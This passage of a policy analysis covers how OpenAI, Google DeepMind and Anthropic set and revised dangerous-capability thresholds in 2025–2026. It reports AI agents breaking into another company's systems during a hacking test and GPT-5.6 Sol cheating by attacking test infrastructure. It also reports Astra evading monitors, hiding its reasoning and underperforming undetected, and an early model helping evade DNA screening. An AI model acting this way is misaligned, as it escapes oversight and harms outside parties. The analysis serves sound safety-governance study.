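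The rating was precautionary because OpenAI treated the model as though it had crossed the threshold without deciding whether it had. The word "definitive" leaves it unclear how much evidence the company had, since it is consistent with both nearly conclusive evidence and a vague concern.

A year later, OpenAI applied the same treatment to a whole product range. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, it treated the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It did the same in September for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, using the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6.

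The fullest account of the reasoning concerns GPT-6 Astra, the larger model that OpenAI released that month. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of laboratory skill that OpenAI used to decide whether to rate Astra High in biology. For three of the tests, the threshold was the score that an expert at about the 80th percentile would get. For the test of hands-on knowledge, it was the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

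| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column affects the result because Astra often refused to answer, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success to avoid underestimating the model. On the 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, Astra gave 38 right answers and the adjustment added 16, raising its score to 54, above the threshold of 48. OpenAI therefore resolved the uncertainty about those 16 questions against itself, as a company with the burden of proof should.

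OpenAI could have reduced the uncertainty, though, by running the 60 questions on a version of Astra that almost never refuses. The framework calls for testing such a version, and OpenAI had one, which it used for the harder biology tests. The results would have shown how many of the refused questions Astra could answer. Counting refusals as successes is safe, but then training a model to refuse more often makes it look more capable.

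Three of the four adjusted scores were above the thresholds. OpenAI thought that two of those three tests might be saturated, meaning that recent models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. It concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High, and added that studies of how much the model helps people in a real laboratory might change that conclusion. Yet at the start of the same chapter, OpenAI wrote that it had determined Astra "reaches" High in biology. That wording presents the rating as a finding, but the evidence that follows supports only a precautionary rating.

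Calling the rating a finding instead of a precaution makes no difference to the safeguards, but it could make a precaution permanent without anyone deciding that it should be. If the rating is a precaution, somebody still has to find out whether the danger is real, and OpenAI had named the studies that could settle it. The question looks closed if the rating is a finding, and most of the tests cannot reopen it, because a test that every new model passes will never show that a model is safe.

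OpenAI was more willing to rule out the Critical threshold in biology. It gave Astra four tests of predicting experimental results, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four, scoring 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on the protein test, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology. These thresholds were preliminary, and OpenAI had set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts, so falling short of them is a weaker basis for ruling out Critical capability than the scores alone suggest.

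The pattern continued in November with GPT-6.2. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Such a list does not show that OpenAI reached the Critical rating by investigation but first applied the High rating as a precaution.

OpenAI's new biology tests were by then aimed mostly at more advanced abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete alone. These tests may help the company notice when a model is approaching Critical, but they are poorly suited to showing whether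 a novice with the model could make a known pathogen.

By late 2026 the biology rating had become a default, but it still changed what users could do. Before Astra's release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested it on requests it should refuse. According to OpenAI, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. This is a small burden on biologists and a reason to find out whether the danger exists.

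Because of the rating, outside testers also kept looking for weaknesses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump. But when the testers switched off the separate filters on an early version, the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup layer, and a company that treated the rating as a formality could easily have missed it.

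### Google DeepMind's earlier alarm

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds caution into its tests. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protection. For each level, staff run early warning evaluations with an alert threshold set below it. When a model reaches the alert threshold, DeepMind must prepare a response, because the model might become dangerous before the next round of testing even if it is not dangerous yet.

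The alert threshold has to be far enough below the critical level that safeguards can be finished before a model reaches that level. Suppose the critical level is a score of 20% on a test, scores rise by one percentage point a month, staff test every three months, and safeguards take four months to build. A model could pass the alert threshold just after a test, and nobody would notice for three months. The alert threshold therefore has to be at least seven points below the critical level, or no higher than 13%. If scores rise by two points a month, it has to be no higher than 6%. An alert threshold set when progress was slow can therefore give too little warning when progress speeds up, even if the test has not changed.

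In the terms used earlier, this is a positive-finding trigger for a less serious event. Someone has to show that the model reached the alert threshold, but not that it reached the critical level. This gives the company a clear instruction before the evidence becomes ambiguous. But poor testing produces no alert, whereas under Anthropic's rule it would leave the safeguards on.

In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. DeepMind reported that the model had enough knowledge of certain weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold for DeepMind's first critical level on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind added safeguards as a precaution, without first finding that the model had reached the critical level itself. The result was similar to OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent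 a few weeks earlier, but OpenAI had relied on its general judgment, while DeepMind was responding to a defined trigger.

Not every alert leads to safeguards on a product. Earlier in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a cyberattack level, and DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up work on protections. An alert commits the developer to prepare, but how much protection follows depends on the response plan.

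### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's largest test of triggering safeguards because a danger could not be ruled out came in cybersecurity. It had first treated a model as having High capability in that area in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company gave no scores at that point, and said only that the preliminary results were strong enough that it could not exclude Critical capability.

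An accident a few weeks earlier made the announcement more urgent. AI agents running a hacking test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model could do damage outside the company during testing. The development safeguards for Critical models are supposed to cover this situation.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the model's weights. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Automated systems read the model's written reasoning and can prompt staff to interrupt Astra.

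This was milder than the halt that the framework prescribes for a Critical model without specified safeguards. The milder response is defensible, since OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical and was announcing safeguards at the same time, but it shows how much discretion the company kept.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The government was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and companies did not yet know how long a review would take or who would carry it out.

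On 18 August OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the new protections. Many other Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

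In the new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they should pause the activity. This procedure is a small-scale case of inability to rule out a danger triggering a safeguard, with the danger, standard of proof, default safeguard and deadline all specified. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

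It is harder to say how much of the slowdown the trigger caused. On 18 August OpenAI attributed the slower pace to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but two weeks later it linked the two-week training pause specifically to the incident. It had also begun isolating its research systems before it reached any conclusion about Astra. The measures that clearly came from the 7 August decision were narrower. OpenAI required the strictest security for all Astra work, paused any work that did not meet that standard, and extended the new monitoring from training and tests to all staff use of Astra with tools.

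### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI replaced its precautionary rating with a finding, saying in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had led it to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the flaws had probably appeared in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling another from the same software. OpenAI therefore also tested it on a new version built from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

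The system card includes other comparisons between the two models, some of them by Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI: software like that used in its own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
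| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests in which Astra attacked widely used, well-defended products. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, it had broken out of a web browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to try the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

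These results are impressive, but they don't match the threshold exactly. The first route to Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described full successes against two. Irregular found serious unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but OpenAI reports that it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have used those results to argue that the threshold had not been met, but OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion. Under a cannot-rule-out trigger, this disagreement would not have affected the safeguards, which is a practical advantage when a definition contains words like "many" and "hardened".

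### What the safeguards had to show

After OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, attention shifted from what the model could do to whether its safeguards were good enough. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not quantify that standard. OpenAI said the safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from attacking well-defended critical systems with Astra, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

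To assess the risk from malicious users, OpenAI tested the model with prompts designed to get past its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and account checks, which these figures don't cover, should stop some of the remaining 8.5%. Four outside companies attacked the system with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches, which had the advantage of access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks. The company added protections against them and continued testing.

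To test for harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is subject to the limits described earlier, and six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

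There was also evidence against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded in sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI pointed out that this behaviour came mostly from tests in which the model had been asked to behave this way.

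Even so, the finding weakens two parts of the case. The first is monitoring, which was one of the main safeguards against harmful actions by the model. The second is the biology tests that OpenAI used to rule out Critical. If a model can hide its abilities, a low score on those tests is weaker evidence that a danger is absent.

OpenAI released Astra to the public with its advanced hacking abilities restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that defensive work such as secure code review was available at launch, but creating working attacks was blocked for the time being. OpenAI planned to give approved security professionals wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI, requests to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited succeeded 2.4% of the time for ordinary users and 92% of the time under Daybreak Blue.

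Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work by businesses and public agencies. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. In terms of the expected-loss rule, the tiered access reduced C without removing it. What remains falls mostly on defenders who have not been approved, and some of the harm will come from flaws they were slower to fix.

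### The British test

Three months after the release, the British government's AI Security Institute published stronger evidence about what the models could do. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had designed with security reviews and no deliberately planted way in. The institute wanted to know whether a model could find a way in by itself.

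Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the network and expected it to hold for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The calculation behind the rule of three also applies when every attempt succeeds, so 12 successes in 12 attempts put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network above roughly 78%.

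This result bears on the second route to Critical, in which a model attacks a hardened target from start to finish given only a broad goal. OpenAI's published evidence on that route had been thinner. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

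The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product. But the threshold concerns what a model can do, and OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra looks well judged given this result. If OpenAI had waited for such evidence before applying any Critical safeguards, it would have waited almost four months from its first warning.

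### What the four weeks bought

OpenAI made its announcement on 7 August, 27 days before it released Astra. On a favourable reading, the trigger gave OpenAI time to test the model and build protections while the danger was still uncertain. A sceptic would say that OpenAI postponed a product by a few weeks, on its own judgment, before releasing it.

The case for the precautionary rating is strongest for the period when Astra was still inside the company. A positive-finding trigger would have left Astra under the controls for a High model until at least 1 September. In the 25 days from 7 August, OpenAI's staff were running a model that could find unknown flaws in real software, only weeks after other models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Tests recreating that incident suggest such behaviour was common in GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 7 August OpenAI could not assume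 that Astra was different. The safeguards paused research and required engineering work and extra computing, but this burden, though substantial, was temporary. Under the expected-loss rule, acting early was clearly right.

The case that the trigger delayed the release itself is weaker. OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trigger delayed it by four weeks, one week or not at all. OpenAI did say it had delayed parts of the release. But the launch came only two days after the public finding, which means the safeguards were essentially ready when OpenAI declared that it needed them. As with Opus 4, early preparation made it easy to be candid about the danger. It is unclear what OpenAI would do if the protections were not ready and a competitor was about to launch.

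The sceptic is also right that OpenAI made the decisions itself. It set the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards sufficient and published a summary of an internal report that outsiders could not read in full. On 28 August, four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical, it restarted the large training run it had been holding back. It said that the new safety and security requirements were in place by the time of the restart. That may well have been true, but OpenAI had both written those requirements and decided that it had met them.

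OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) records that in June the company limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI invited government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra, but the company's framework gave none of them the power to prolong the pause.

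## Anthropic's replacement of the rule in 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was also struggling to show that its models fell short of a different threshold, for automating AI research. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold but admitted that such conclusions were getting harder to support. Anthropic (2026) repeated the admission in its public policy log on 10 February, writing that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than the company would have liked.

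A model would cross this threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff could rule this out by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models can do such tasks, staff need to argue directly that a model cannot do the researcher's whole job.

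A model that crossed AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had been using since May 2025. It also needed a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised a "sabotage risk report" for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day. The result resembled a precautionary rating, because Anthropic did much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

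Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but version 2.2 of its policy had set a harder test, requiring staff to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic replaced the policy.

### Why Anthropic gave up the old rule

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected the thresholds to build agreement about danger. When a model crossed one, the company would protect its own product and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Parts of the plan had worked. ASL-3 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and California, New York and the European Union had begun requiring developers to publish such frameworks.

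The evidence on biological risk remained inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Slower studies, including a laboratory trial, also left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and said its own uncertainty was a weak argument for action across the industry.

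This weakness comes from the trigger itself, because a rule that protects people well under uncertainty does little to convince them that the danger is real. In the earlier example with 40 attempts, a cannot-rule-out trigger required safeguards 99.9% of the time for a dangerous model with a 25% success rate, and 89% of the time for a safe one with a 12.5% success rate. Suppose an outsider thinks a new model is equally likely to be either one. Learning that the trigger has required safeguards raises the chance that the model is the dangerous one only from 50% to about 53%. The chance would rise above 99% if a positive-finding trigger had required them, but that trigger catches the dangerous model only about one time in ten.

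That explains why Anthropic stopped expecting its thresholds to work as an alarm. But the rule was written for exactly this kind of uncertainty, and Anthropic gave other reasons for no longer applying it to itself. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have needed at least enough security to stop foreign states from stealing its weights. Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which calls its strictest security standard "currently not possible" and expects meeting it to require help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, Anthropic said that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. The company also argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development.

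Another reason concerns honesty. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. They conclude that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow.

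These are good reasons to change what the trigger activates, but they do not require changing who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic weakened both the presumption that a model has crossed a threshold unless staff show otherwise and the consequences that follow from it. It could have kept the presumption and only made the consequences milder, for example by requiring an outside review of the evidence. The consequences would then have been mild enough for the company to admit uncertainty freely.

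### Versions 2.2 and 3.4 side by side

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, differs from the 2025 text on most of the points that matter for a rule that triggers safeguards when a danger cannot be ruled out.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When a model counts as over a threshold | Staff cannot show that it is safely below | For automated research, Anthropic determines that it is over |
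| If safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model or delete its weights | No general duty to stop, but Anthropic must publish its view of the risk and explain why the benefits justify it |
| Competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent protection | Anthropic must delay only in certain cases, and only with clear or strong evidence about its rivals |
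| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the decision relies heavily on comparison with rivals |
| Outside review | Yearly check on procedure | Yearly check on procedure, plus review of the risk assessment in some cases |

The most important change, shown in the first row, is that the trigger is now a positive finding rather than an inability to rule out the danger. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not make the required showing, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. Version 3.4 has no such sentence. Anthropic will consider the automated-research threshold met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. If the evidence is inconclusive, Anthropic has not made that determination, so the threshold is not met.

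The provisions on competitors changed in the same way. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and reserve the right to lower it, whereas now it starts lower and promises to do more if others do or if it has a clear lead. The evidence required weakens this promise further. Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. In those cases, it has no duty to delay, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

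Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It has no procedure like the old policy's for returning a model to ASL-2. The protections began as a precaution while staff studied Opus 4, and they have become a standing commitment even though the studies never settled whether the model needed them.

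### Where Anthropic still has to make a case

Version 3.4 still places a burden on developers in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. For weapons, the argument has to cover both people who use the product and people who steal the weights. For automated research, it must also cover malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive.

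This standard is demanding, but it applies later in the process. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show either that a model was not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards or that the safeguards were adequate. The recommendations keep only the argument about adequacy, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if others do not. They do improve on version 2.2 on the question of who should judge. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, whereas under version 2.2 it judged its own case. No outside body yet has that power over Anthropic.

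Uncertainty is still enough to cross one of the new thresholds, on sabotage by AI systems. It covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to act independently and covertly, where it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The recommended argument can be simple at first but must become stronger as the risk becomes harder to rule out. This threshold is close to a cannot-rule-out trigger, but Anthropic itself mainly commits to describing its models' abilities and behaviour, how it monitors them, and how much risk remains.

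Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering public models and some models used only inside the company. In these reports, it must set out its evidence, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, say whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It also promises to acknowledge significant risk from its own models even when rivals' models are just as dangerous.

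In the legal terms introduced earlier, Risk Reports impose a burden of production without a burden of persuasion. Anthropic must provide its reasoning, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead even if it convinces nobody. The company may find it easier to be candid when admitting a risk does not automatically stop a product. But such admissions protect people only if somebody responds to them, and Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because governments had been slow to act.

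Outside review is the strongest check in the new policy, but it is required only in narrow conditions. Anthropic must commission a review when a Risk Report covers a model it has concluded is over the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The requirement does not apply if Anthropic is unsure whether the model is over the threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly unredacted report.

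### How the research threshold moved

Anthropic redefined automated research three times in under five months. Version 2.2 had two thresholds, AI R&D-4 for replacing an entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The company measured acceleration in effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in method. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power grew about 4.2 times a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements to finished models a factor of 3. Together, these multiplied effective compute by about 35 each year. Two years of that growth in one year would multiply it by 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

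Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped AI R&D-4 and kept a version of AI R&D-5. *Version 3.1* (2026) then replaced the fixed historical comparison, and version 3.4 added another condition.

| Date | Automated research counts as reached when |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI R&D-4: a model can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. AI R&D-5: effective compute grows about 1,000 times in a year |
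| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| July 2026 | Same as April, except that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly |

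The February change raised the research threshold. Under version 2.2, a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job would have required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Under version 3.0, the same model did not reach the threshold. Anthropic made the change just as it was reporting that it could barely rule out the lower threshold. The sabotage threshold partly fills the gap, because Anthropic has to describe the capabilities and behaviour of models that reach it. But Williams and Freund note that the company no longer commits to producing the written case.

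The April change was partly a clarification. Readers had asked whether doubling meant twice as much progress or twice as much work per researcher, and Anthropic confirmed that it meant progress. The difference is large, since doubling each researcher's work need not double progress. However, Anthropic also replaced a fixed number with a comparison to a world in which AI had not helped, which nobody can observe. On its website, Anthropic said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it called the revisions mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

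In July, Anthropic changed the threshold again, making the acceleration test strictly harder to meet. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI helped was a factor of 9 a year, but chip shortages would now limit it to a factor of 4 without AI. With AI's help, it reaches a factor of 16, which is two years of progress at the slower rate (4 × 4). That is fast enough under the April wording. The July wording also requires two years of progress at the old rate within one year, which is a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic also now requires that the trend be likely to lead to still greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could lead to" it.

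Anthropic said it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones at an ever faster pace. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at its earlier pace. This is a reasonable description of runaway progress, and outsiders can check the historical rate more easily than they can estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. But the threshold also determines when outside review can become compulsory, and a company that cannot tell how much of its progress comes from AI needs that review before the pace of progress has doubled.

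### How the weapons threshold moved

In version 2.2, the threshold for more advanced weapons covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, enough for a team with the skills of newly qualified biology PhDs to approach the abilities of a world-class state team. Version 3.0 broadened this to include help to any threat actor, such as a well-supported expert team, but counted only weapons that could do damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

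In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold to better match the threat it had in mind. A model now reaches the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is the main obstacle to making new chemical or biological weapons. The model has to help the team through the whole process, from designing the agent to releasing it, and the weapon has to be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

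The lower damage requirement covers more models. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 counts now but would not have counted in February. However, a model must now provide more help to count. A model that significantly speeds up one difficult step for an expert team could have counted in February, but no longer does if the team still needs to recruit the specialist.

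The rewrite defined the danger more clearly by specifying the attackers, the obstacle and the comparison. It also made the danger easier to rule out, because testers can show that the model cannot replace the specialist by finding one essential step it cannot do. That may be scientifically sound, but testers would have to be confident that the team could not do the missing step itself or work around it.

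Anthropic also changed what happens at this threshold. In 2025 it expected to need ASL-4 protections. By July 2026 it had committed itself to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of biological and chemical uses, and had moved the stronger security standard to its recommendations for the industry. It had also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in version 3.0 and suggest that Anthropic may have come to consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

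### METR checks the February report

With version 3.0, Anthropic published its first Risk Report. It concluded that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

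METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models were scoring too well on most of its tests of autonomous work for the results to be informative. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

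An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. A survey meant to rule out a danger needs to distinguish between them, and METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. The 50% cut-off would make more sense under a positive-finding trigger, where the question is whether the model has probably crossed the threshold.

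Even so, five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told the reviewers that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR considered it inaccurate to count a missing answer as a no.

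METR saw no sign that the company had pressed these employees hard, although it received only summaries of the conversations. A larger problem is that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question and understated the risk, nobody would have found out. The survey's wording may also have influenced the results. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

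METR also objected to the argument itself, because a model that cannot fully automate AI research might still greatly speed it up. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences without explaining why AI research would be automated first.

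METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests since the model's release and months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a scientific field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the February report. METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion but not the way the company reached it, because much of the reassuring evidence became available only after months of public use, too late for a decision that has to be made before release.

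Anthropic's response was limited but useful. It gave METR more evidence, including examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6, and METR thought this made the risk look meaningfully lower. METR also prepared a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it did not do so or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto, and they should, because readers cannot tell how many critical reviews a veto has stopped.

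The review took about two months from its official start on 6 March. By the time it came out, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR also left out the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons because it was reviewing only automated research. Those sections concerned the safeguards that had been missing from the contractor platforms since May 2025.

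Anthropic itself disclosed that failure in the August Risk Report, as the policy requires for noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. This is evidence that Risk Reports can reveal embarrassing facts, but the disclosure came four months after the company had fixed the problem. Mowshowitz notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, which he considers quite a long gap at the current pace of AI development. He also thinks the Trust should request an outside review of the next report.

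### The cost of a broad biology filter

Anthropic's biology safeguards were already affecting scientists while the company was changing its rules for future dangers. The filter on Claude Fable 5 blocked many harmless requests before staff retrained it.

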